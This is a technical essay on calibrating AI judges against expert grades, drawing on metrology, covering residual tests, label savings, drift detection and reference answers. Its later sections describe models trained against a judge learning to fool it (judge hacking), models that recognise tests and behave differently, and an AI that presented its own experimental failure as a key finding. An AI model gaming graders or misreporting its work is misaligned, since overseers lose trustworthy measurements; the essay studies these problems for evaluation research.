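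Expert grading takes time, and it can take more from one generation of models to the next. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by human experts, warns that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A new group of experts would also give somewhat different grades. If a team keeps some old answers and their grades, it can have the new experts grade the same answers and see how far the two groups differ before it compares models.

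A smaller sample can test whether the old calibration still works. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes such a test for each new "policy", its term for a model with its prompt and settings.

1. The team collects judge scores for many answers from a base policy, and more trustworthy reference scores for some of them.
2. It fits a curve that converts a judge score into an expected reference score. The curve can also take answer length into account.
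3. For a new policy, it collects about 50 to 200 reference scores and subtracts the curve's prediction from each. The differences are called residuals.
4. If the mean residual is compatible with zero, the team reuses the curve. Otherwise it recalibrates the judge for that policy or declines to report a level, meaning an absolute score.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on answers to 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the base policy. Three new policies passed: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth, designed to give poor and confusing answers, failed. Its mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the curve had greatly overestimated the quality of its answers. They therefore decline to report a level for this policy, but keep its place in the ranking because it still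 came last.

The reference scores in this experiment came from GPT-5, not from people, and the judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. The experiment therefore shows that one model's scores can predict another's across three fairly similar policies. If both models overrate the same persuasive mistakes, that shared error will not appear in the residuals. A team that wants to know what experts would say needs expert labels in step 3.

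A shift of −0.31 is also easy to detect, but the shift in the running example is much smaller. If 80% of the older models' answers were good, a curve fitted to them would predict 81% for the new model, when the true figure is 75%. With 100 expert labels, the test would detect this 6-point shift only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 320 labels. A pass with 50 or 100 labels therefore rules out only large errors, and the team should report how large a shift the test could have missed.

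The test also checks only the average. If the curve scores long answers too high and short ones too low, the errors can cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter test that checks the residuals separately in ten bands.

When a policy fails, the team could add the mean residual to the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but do not use it by default, because it fixes only the mean. That seems too strict for a team that needs only the mean. If the labels are a random sample of the new policy's answers, the corrected estimate is essentially the PPI estimate, which is unbiased. Its uncertainty must include the scatter of the residuals.

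The curve depends on how common good answers were in the calibration data, a weakness Rogan–Gladen does not have. Landesberg and Narayan tested both methods on pairs of responses to estimate how often response A wins. When they lowered A's share of wins in the calibration data from about 51% to 30%, the curve's estimate was 14 points too low, while Rogan–Gladen's error stayed below one point. When the calibration and test data had the same share, the curve's intervals were about nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. The curve is therefore the better choice for small changes to a prompt, but riskier for a new model that may be much stronger than the old ones.

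#### How many labels a judge can save

Once the team has labels for the new model, it can combine them with the judge's verdicts using PPI++. This saves few labels when the new model is about as good as the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the new model is right, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than half. The proof assumes the team chooses the labelled answers at random.

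How many expert labels a judge saves depends on how much of the variance in those labels its verdicts explain. If the verdicts explain a share R², then n labels with unlimited verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − R²) labels without a judge. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. A judge that passes everything fits this description but is useless. The best judge with that agreement rate fails all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Its verdicts explain 44% of the variance, so 100 labels are as good as 180 without a judge. If the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement rate rise together toward 100%, this figure approaches 200 but stays below it.

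Dorner and colleagues also measured how many labels a judge could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses. Adding the judge's verdicts helped less than doubling the number of labels in every case except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU the gain was often far smaller. Those models are old, but the proof does not depend on the model generation. In the running example, the judge's verdicts explain 19% of the variance on the new model, so 200 labels combined with the verdicts are worth at most about 246 labels alone.

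Using a judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts can save somewhat more labels, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit on those savings. The limit is higher if judging is much easier than the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the judged model could reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter.

#### Choosing which answers to label

The answers on which a judge is least confident may not be the ones that most need an expert's grade. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested whether confidence is a good guide by having a frontier model, GPT-5.6, read descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and predict the results of 100 rolls. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was so informative that the predictions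 were almost exact.

Lail then used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Choosing which pairs to label by an estimate of the judge's epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty, which also includes disagreement among people. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3 units, and this method needs no model of the judge.

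For a new model, this suggests having experts label more of the kinds of answers that the old calibration hardly covered. The team then has to correct for the oversampling. If experts label long answers at twice the rate of short ones, each long answer should count half as much as a short one in the estimated share.

### Making the outputs easier to grade

A laboratory can dilute a blood sample that is too concentrated for its assay. Similarly, when an answer lies outside a judge's range, a team can split it into parts that the judge checks separately or give the judge a reference answer. Either change creates a different judge, which needs its own calibration.

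#### Splitting the work into steps

*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues for splitting an overall score into separate criteria. A judge that assigns one overall score has to weigh many aspects at once, which takes a strong model. Judging a single criterion is simpler.

Small judges can check individual rubric items fairly well. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge with about 20 billion parameters agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items (κ = 0.76). *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge for legal answers that derives criteria from a correct answer, then checks each criterion. It matched the scores of four legal experts much more closely than a judge that gave one overall grade did.

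Neither result shows that splitting works for a model stronger than those in the calibration. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 criteria for each of three research systems. Agreement was highest for the weakest system (κ = 0.65) and lowest for the top-ranked one (κ = 0.40 overall and 0.31 on the most important criteria). Part of this drop may be an artefact, since kappa tends to be low when nearly every verdict is a pass. But *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in 105,600 evaluations of 32 models, where the judges' scores were least consistent for high-quality outputs. *Hard2Verify* also found that judges checking mathematics step by step missed more errors by stronger models.

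Splitting can even make a judge worse, because errors on the parts accumulate. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and is good only if all of them are correct. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps will pass a good solution only 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20), if its errors are independent. If it also catches 70% of wrong steps, its specificity for a solution with one wrong step is 80%, because it sometimes misses the wrong step but rejects the solution over a correct one. Youden's J is then 0.46, compared with 0.60 for the judge in the running example, which grades whole answers. If the step-by-step judge rejected only 0.5% of correct steps and caught 90% of wrong ones, J would be 0.81.

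The validation can follow the rules for dilution. Instead of samples with a known concentration, the team needs long answers that experts have graded as a whole, including some from the new model. The team splits each answer, has the judge grade the parts, combines the verdicts by a fixed rule and compares the result with the experts' grade. As with dilution factors, the validation holds only up to the largest number of parts tested. A team that has tested solutions of up to 20 steps has no evidence about solutions of 200 steps, where even a 0.5% error rate on correct steps would reject 63% of good solutions.

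Grading the parts of an answer separately misses some mistakes. Every step of a proof can be correct even though the proof omits a case, and a research report can summarise each source it cites accurately but leave out one that contradicts it. The team therefore needs a separate check for completeness, and should include omissions like these in its validation set.

Agreement among judges cannot replace a comparison with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split rubrics into smaller criteria and rewrote the unclear ones without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

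#### Supplying a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer can compare the model's answer to it instead of solving the problem. This is one way to make judging easier than the task, which is when Dorner's limit can be exceeded. The team needs one trustworthy answer per question but can reuse it for every later model, whereas labels apply only to one model's answers.

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), reference answers raised the average accuracy of 11 open judges from 72.3% to 79.1%. The weaker judges gained the most, but human-edited references also helped frontier judges on a difficult test set.

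*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 small, fast judges on JudgeBench, which has questions with verifiable answers. With a reference answer, 11 of them scored 90% to 93%, statistically indistinguishable from Opus, one of Anthropic's large models. Kev-4B, one of the other three, scored 88% overall but only 79% on code, where Opus scored 98%. References made grading worse where no single answer is correct. On a test of precise instruction-following, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

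The team first has to establish that each question has only one correct answer, or that the judge accepts correct answers that differ from the reference. This matters more as models improve, because a stronger model may find a valid solution that the person who wrote the reference did not consider. Experts should therefore check some of the answers that the judge marked wrong for not matching the reference.

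The team also has to check that the judge follows the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and asked judges to grade answers against them. Even strong judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted their training. The false references were artificial and sometimes implausible, but a real reference can also contradict what the judge learned, especially on a hard question that the judge would get wrong. A team can run the same test on its own questions. If the judge marks an answer wrong even though it matches the reference, the reference has not brought that question into the judge's range.

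### Comparing two versions of a model

A team that has updated a model may only need to know whether the model got better or worse. In that case, the team can run the same judge on both versions and report the difference, without any expert labels.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) develops this method for detecting whether retraining has changed a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting human oversight. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to classify their answers as aligned or not aligned.

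Kaplan starts with a null test, in which one unchanged model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In 40 such tests with questions about self-interest, the differences averaged 0.6 percentage points but were typically about 3 points in size, presumably because positive and negative differences partly cancelled in the average. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 tests, the number expected by chance.

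The noise determines the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change the method would detect 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, it was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. Most of the noise came from the tested models' randomness and only 2 to 16% from the judge, so Kaplan recommends adding questions rather than using a better judge.

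If the method finds no change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. A result might be "within 3 points of the old version", which is more informative than "no significant change".

#### Why constant errors cancel

Kaplan argues that the judge does not have to be more capable than the model it grades, as long as its errors are the same for both versions. The equation for the pass rate shows why. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for an old version with a share θ₁ of good answers and a new version with a share θ₂, then

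p₂ − p₁ = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)(θ₂ − θ₁).

The term 1 − q₀ cancels because it shifts both pass rates by the same amount, leaving only the slope, Youden's J. With J = 0.6, a true fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 3 points. The measured change has the right sign, and zero still means no change, but the team needs to know J to report the true size. It also needs more data to detect the smaller difference. If the pass rates are around 80% and all answers are independent, it takes about 2,800 answers from each version to detect a 3-point change 80% of the time. Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces this number.

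The null test cannot verify the assumption that the judge's errors are constant across models, because both samples come from the same model. In the running example, the share of good answers falls from 80% for the older model to 75% for the new one, but the judge's pass rate would rise from 78% to 80%. The judge would have passed a null test on either model.

The assumption is most plausible for small changes to one model, as in Kaplan's experiments, where the versions differed only by a limited amount of extra training. It is weak for a new generation of models or another developer's model. In the transfer experiments, a judge's error rates differed greatly even between two models of similar accuracy.

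#### The limits Kaplan gives

A comparison cannot detect a change that lies entirely in the judge's blind spots or in behaviour that none of the questions test. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it is a more serious problem, because it defeats any method based on test questions, even with a very capable judge. Kaplan's questions looked like tests. How test-like they looked did not predict how much the answers changed, but the experiments did not include a model that deliberately hid a change.

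The result also applies only to the settings under which the models answered. Kaplan trained Qwen on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two versions differed by about 1 point on the self-interest questions, too little to detect. With reasoning off, the version trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. Kaplan also found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same model, so both versions should run on the same server.

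Pairwise grading is another kind of comparison. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) suggested that absolute scores are likely to vary more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. But a pairwise judge can favour a model for its style, and the pairwise method that predicted capability from transcripts failed in mathematics when the first reasoning models arrived.

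### Extrapolating with a wider uncertainty

A team that needs an absolute result but cannot get new labels can still estimate how far the judge's error rates might have moved. It can do this by adapting Medina's comparison of a force sensor's partial ranges, using successive generations of models in place of the partial ranges. The procedure and figures below are an illustration, not an established method. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question, whether judges trained specifically for grading are future-proof.

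1. The team measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each generation, with the same version of the judge and the same rubric.
2. It sets aside the labels for the newest generation and predicts the error rates from the earlier ones. The simplest prediction is that nothing has changed since the previous generation.
3. It compares the prediction with the labels it set aside. If the two differ by more than sampling error, it widens the prediction until they agree.
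4. It applies the same allowance to the new model, starting from the error rates for the newest labelled generation.

Suppose sensitivity was 0.90 in all three labelled generations, and specificity was as follows.

| Generation | Bad answers labelled | Bad answers that the judge failed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| Late 2025 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 125 | 0.625 |

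The prediction for early 2026 is 0.75, which is 0.125 too high. Sampling error explains a difference of only about 0.09, so the team allows for a further change of 0.125 in either direction. Specificity for the new model could then be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

The judge passes 80% of the new model's answers. With a specificity of 0.50, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.80 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.40, or 75%. With a specificity of 0.75, it gives 0.55/0.65, or 85%. The team therefore reports 75–85%. If it had pooled the three generations, it would have used a specificity of 0.69 and reported 83%, without showing that the figure depended on an assumption.

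*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) likewise uses limits on a judge's sensitivity and specificity, taken from a validation against outside data, to calculate limits on the true rate. The result is only as good as the limits on sensitivity and specificity. Shen and colleagues warn of a related trade-off in their own method, where intervals that are too tight cause bias and intervals that are too loose add little information. In the example, also letting sensitivity vary between 0.85 and 0.95 would widen the result to 67–92%.

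Sampling error in the pass rate alone widens the range to about 69–89% with 1,000 answers from the new model, and to 73–86% with 10,000.

#### How far to trust the range

The allowance is based on very few comparisons, as it was in Medina's data. The team has seen specificity change twice, by 0.05 and by 0.125. Even if the next change is of the same general kind, it has a one in three chance of being larger than both. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the team would need 19 earlier changes, which would take almost ten years at two generations a year. It can get more comparisons by labelling several models in each generation. But if the new model is of a new kind, as the first reasoning models were, the earlier changes may be of little use in predicting how specificity will change.

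The method saves work only if the labels already exist. When 17% of answers are bad, experts have to read about 1,200 answers to find 200 bad ones. A team willing to do that much labeling should use 200 of those labels on the new model's answers, which would give an uncertainty of about 6 points without any assumption about the judge's error rates.

Afrin and Shihab prove that some assumption is unavoidable without such labels. Their proof concerns the probabilities that a judge attaches to its verdicts. Suppose all the unlabelled answers in a new domain look the same to the judge, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. Any method receives identical data in both cases, so it must give the same probability in both. A probability of 0.5 is off by 0.25 in either case, while 0.4 is off by 0.15 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. No probability brings the larger of the two errors below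 0.25.

The same reasoning applies to pass rates. A pass rate of 80% could come from a model that gives 75% good answers and a judge with a specificity of 0.50, or from a model that gives 85% good answers and a judge with a specificity of 0.75. Grading more unlabelled answers cannot show which is true.

Labels remove this problem, but a formal guarantee requires many. Afrin and Shihab derive a certificate that can show with 95% confidence that an old calibration fails in a new domain. To keep the allowance for sampling error in each measured average to 0.05, a team needs 1,266 labels per domain. The formula adds up several of these allowances, so even then the certificate catches only severe failures. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected 13% of the harmful transfers. A calibration that it does not reject may still be bad. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a team with few labels should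 use them to recalibrate the judge. Recalibrating with only 16 labels helped in most of their transfers.

### Wording for a result outside the range

A statement for an AI judge should include how the team got the result, unlike NATA's note about unaccredited results. For example, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis of rare diseases, reports an accuracy between 5.2% and 24.4% as "a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval", because the limits come from an assumption rather than sampling. It also reports the point at which each of its conclusions would fail.

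In the running example, the claim that at least 80% of the new model's answers are good holds only if specificity is at least 0.60. The range for specificity, 0.50 to 0.75, includes values below that, so the team cannot make the claim. The team could state the extrapolated result as follows (Model X and the figures are invented).

Model X is outside the judge's calibrated range, and no expert has graded its answers. The judge passed 80% of 10,000 answers. If it passes 90% of good answers and fails 50–75% of bad ones, experts would pass an estimated 75–85%. The 50% and 75% limits come from expert labels for three earlier generations of models. The 75–85% range is a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval, and sampling error in the pass rate adds up to two points at either end. The data do not establish that at least 80% of the answers are good, because that would require the judge to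 fail at least 60% of the bad ones.

A comparison needs different wording, because the team knows neither the level nor the exact size of the change.

The share of Model X's outputs that the judge passed fell by 4 percentage points from version 1 to version 2 (95% interval: 1 to 7 points). The pass rates of two samples from version 1 differed by 0.5 points. The fall indicates lower quality if the judge makes the same errors on both versions, but nobody has used expert labels to check whether it does. Both versions ran with reasoning switched on, and the result does not apply to other settings.

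If the old calibration has failed a residual test and the team cannot recalibrate, the team should report the raw pass rate only with a warning.

> The judge passed 80% of Model X's answers, which is not an estimate of the share that experts would pass. In a check against 100 expert labels for the model, the existing calibration overestimated quality by 12 points (95% interval: 4 to 20 points), so the team reports no quality level for this model.

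## Where the comparison with instruments fails

The range statement for Model J excludes any model trained on the judge's grades, because training changes the model in whatever way raises those grades. The load in a press does not change in response to the force sensor's reading. Stating a wider uncertainty is a poor remedy, because the team does not know in advance how much the model will change. Judges differ from instruments in several other ways that affect calibration, and metrologists already have methods for handling some of them.

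### Models trained on the judge's grades

Developers use AI judges in reinforcement learning when no program can check the answers. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Every judge gives high scores to some wrong answers, so the model can also learn to write more of those. Researchers call this judge hacking.

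In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how fast and how far judge hacking goes. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and did not change during training. The study used eight judges in 12 combinations, with two to four training runs for each.

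Before training, Wang calibrated each judge on answers from both models, then set the pass mark for each combination so that the judge passed 80% of the correct answers. The table shows five combinations. Accuracy was measured on 200 problems outside the training set.

| Judge | Judged model | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed in steps 101–150 | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
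|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

No combination gained more than 4 points of accuracy on average at any stage. When Wang replaced the judge with an answer key, the same training raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval: 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's grades explain that model's lack of progress. The answer key made no detectable difference for the 0.5B model either.

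Most of the wrong answers that passed were fluent and looked ordinary. In one that the 7B judge passed, the model set up the problem correctly and then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

Suppose a team had corrected the later pass rates with the error rates from before the training, and the judge still passed 80% of correct answers. For the 0.5B model and the 3B judge, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give an accuracy of 108%, which is impossible, so the team would notice the error. For the 1.5B model and the 7B judge, it would give 83%, although the true accuracy was still 61%. With the better judge, the team would get a believable result and report a false gain of 22 points.

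Wang's main question was whether hacking depends on the judge itself or on the capability gap between the judge and the model. Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the model's accuracy. The gap was larger between the 3B judge and the 0.5B model (2.40) than between the 7B judge and the 1.5B model (1.49). If the gap determined how quickly hacking developed, it should have taken at least as long with the 3B judge. But after about 26 steps, the 3B judge was passing half of the wrong answers it would have caught before the training, while the 7B judge took about 90 steps to reach the same level.

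Across all 12 combinations, the final depth of the hacking correlated −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). This favours the judge over the gap as the explanation, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the two formally.

The experiment did not test the most important case, a model clearly stronger than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and that judge was about as good at the problems as the model. All the judges were small and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Reasoning judges may not solve the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained against such judges scored well with a more trusted judge, but partly by writing adversarial outputs.

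A model trained against an AI judge can get better at fooling it. Instruments also disturb what they measure, but those effects can be simpler to handle. For example, a cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, and the user can correct for it. A more useful comparison is with the repair of a force sensor, which ends the sensor's calibration. The team can treat training the same way and calibrate the judge again on outputs from the trained model.

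It can also keep a second judge out of the training. When Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, it accepted hardly any extra ones. The answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often, so a second judge is only a partial safeguard.

The convention of stating a calibrated range still applies to AI judges, with one change. A judge's range statement must describe how developers trained and selected the models being judged, whereas a sensor's doesn't need to include the history of the load. Choosing the best of many versions of a model by the judge's grade probably has the same kind of effect as training on that grade, but weaker.

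### Errors that the judge and the judged model share

A force sensor and a press share little that could make both wrong in the same way. An AI judge and the model it judges may have learned from much of the same text, so the judge may miss the same mistakes that the model misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using mistakes that a model could fix only with help.

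Researchers took responses by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. One kind of error was the omission of a crucial detail. For example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts would delete every account because the condition limiting it to inactive ones was missing. Gemini 3 Flash or the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty response twice, once with feedback explaining the fix and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions.

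The judge should have preferred the revision made with feedback when only that revision fixed the error. It did so in 81% of 574 such cases when Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, but in only 55% of 205 cases when Gemini 3 Flash did. The remaining cases include ties. The judge could recognise the planted errors in a simpler setting. In direct comparisons, it preferred the original response to the faulty but otherwise almost identical version in 97 to 99% of cases.

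Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the errors Gemini 3 Flash could not fix alone were also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge, because the two models are close in capability. As a further test, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It picked the corrected revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72% of the time for those it could not.

Errors that one model cannot fix may be hard for every model, so these results do not distinguish shared blind spots from difficulty. Either way, the judge is least reliable on the mistakes that the judged model is most likely to leave in.

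The judge did even worse on real conversations, where it preferred the corrected revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less trustworthy because a model labeled which revisions had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators was only κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

AI judges can also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which advanced capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

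An example from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's tasks, shows how such a preference could arise. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. A judge that misunderstood the experiment in the same way would have no reason to lower the grade.

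Metrology has a rule for errors with a common cause. In the build-up system, the three sensors have a larger joint uncertainty if the same machine calibrated all of them. The same reasoning applies to a panel of judges. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same answer only 9% of the time. But if every current model misses the same 20% of wrong answers, and the judges' other misses are independent, both miss about 21%, and ten such judges would still all miss about 20%.

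The rule therefore applies to AI judges too, but the team has to know how many errors the judges share, and it can learn this only from labels that come from outside the models. Until it has those labels, it should not count agreement among related judges as independent evidence.

### Answers that experts cannot grade

Labels from outside the models usually come from people, who have limits too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it prohibitively difficult to have people compare the revised responses, because these were long and covered so many specialised subjects. For 110 of the responses with planted errors, they asked annotators the easier question of whether a revision had fixed a known error. The annotators still lacked the expertise to answer in 16 cases, and they could not rule out that the revisions had introduced new mistakes.

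If nobody can supply reference labels, the chain of calibrations cannot start. In some fields, though, the reference does not depend on human grading.

Mathematics is the clearest case. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and a person reading one line per second without a break would need 197 days to finish it. But it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on four grounds in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

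1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the communities' library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

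*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks, one of which took less than half an hour. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, so Claude took part in both the proof and the checking. The checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can rerun, so this overlap does not create a problem of shared errors.

The laws of logic work here like a unit's definition in metrology. They determine what counts as a proof, so no expert has to grade the steps. People are still needed for the first of the four grounds, because if the formal statement had differed from the real hypothesis, every checker would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that many experts have read. For a new program, someone has to write the specification, and a proof that the program meets a faulty one is worth little. For legal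 advice or a research plan, it is hard to see what the formal statement would be.

A proof checker also tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is clear or its ideas are useful. The two communities still look to mathematicians to explain the new ideas in this proof.

For formal proofs, the checker makes the judge unnecessary. It could also provide reference labels for a judge that grades proofs in ordinary language. If a model writes each proof in both forms and Lean accepts the formal version, the ordinary one is probably right too. If Lean rejects it, the model may only have made a mistake in the translation. To get answers that are certain to be wrong, a team could ask models to prove statements already disproved in Lean, since every such "proof" must contain an error. The resulting sensitivity and specificity would apply to mathematics but, because of commutability, would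 be poor evidence about the judge's grades for essays.

Software tests, answer keys and the outcomes of forecasts are also independent of human grading, but they can be wrong. Wang used a program to extract the final number from each solution and compare it with the answer key. In a sample of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, the program was wrong on 5.7% of them. A team that calibrates against such a reference has to account for the reference's error rate, as it would for experts.

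Metrological traceability is possible for AI judges wherever experts or an independent check can settle what a good answer is. Where neither can, traceability isn't possible. The team can still report how often judges agree with one another, but it has no basis for using their grades to estimate what share of answers are good.

### The missing law

Laboratories use Planck's law to extend the temperature scale far above the silver point. A comparable law for AI judges would have to predict their error rates on a stronger model from something the team can measure in advance.

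The capability gap is an obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), as Wang describes it, models how the success of oversight depends on the gap between the two sides' task-specific Elo ratings. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. A player 400 points ahead should score about 91% of the points. If a judge's chance of catching a mistake followed such a curve, a team could fit the curve on older models and use it to predict the chance for a new one.

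Wang's results suggest that the gap would not be enough. Two combinations with fairly similar gaps (1.76 and 1.49) took 14 and 45 steps to reach the same level of hacking. The judge's family also mattered. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters graded the same 0.5B model. By the end of training, the Qwen judge was passing 37% of the wrong answers it would have caught before, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo-2 judge 85%. These experiments test training against a judge, mostly one at least as large as the model, whereas a law of oversight would be most useful for weaker judges. They make it unsafe to assume that one curve fits judges from different families, but they do not refute Engels and colleagues' model.

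A law could use other variables. Wang tested how well eight measures of a judge, all available before training, predicted the depth of hacking. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the depth in the first eight combinations, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formulas and tested them on three new judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the chosen measure were off by 0.19 on average, and those from AUC by 0.10. Three judges are too few to say which measure is better, but the chosen one lost the advantage it had on the judges used to select it.

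Another encouraging result concerns reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. Wang reports that Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the curve describing how models exploit a reward model changes smoothly with the reward model's size. Such a regularity could serve the same purpose as Medina's polynomial for the force sensor, whose form also needed support from tests at full load. A team could test the curve against expert labels for successive generations of models. Engineers have decades of experience with how metal deforms, and a curve for judges would need to pass many such tests before it deserved similar trust. For now, AI judges have no equivalent of the convention of extrapolating by a known law.

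### Judges that change without notice

A company that hosts a model can update it without changing the model's name. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had earlier compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Neither study was about grading, but a judge built on a model like these could change just as much.

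Laboratories choose recalibration intervals on the assumption that instruments drift gradually. A hosted judge may stay the same for months and then change overnight, so an expiry date on its calibration offers little protection. Drug-testing laboratories use a better model, analysing control samples in every run. A team can do the same by storing a set of answers and having the judge grade them again with each new batch.

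Kaplan's data suggest how sensitive this check could be. When the judge graded the same 600 answers a second time, 98.5% of its labels stayed the same, so about nine changed. If the judge stays the same, chance would rarely push that number above 15, so a team that sees 30 changes can be fairly sure that the judge has changed. It can then measure the new error rates on its old labelled answers. The control set should include recent answers, because an update might affect only those.

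A team can avoid most of the problem by using a model with public weights and storing a copy. Unlike a force sensor, the stored model does not wear out, although the software and hardware that run it can still affect its grades. Periodic recalibration therefore needs only a small change, which is to check the judge with every batch instead of at fixed intervals.

### Comparisons between evaluators

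A laboratory may not notice its own mistakes, so ISO/IEC 17025 also requires it to compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. In an intercomparison, several laboratories measure the same item. A common test divides the difference between two results by √(U₁² + U₂²), where U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. A value above one suggests that at least one laboratory has made a mistake or understated its uncertainty.

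Suppose two teams use different judges to estimate the share of good answers from the same model. One reports 83% ± 10 points and the other 70% ± 5. The difference is 13 points, and the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties is 11.2, so the ratio is 1.16. Because the ratio is above 1, the teams would have to look for the cause of the difference, even though their intervals overlap.

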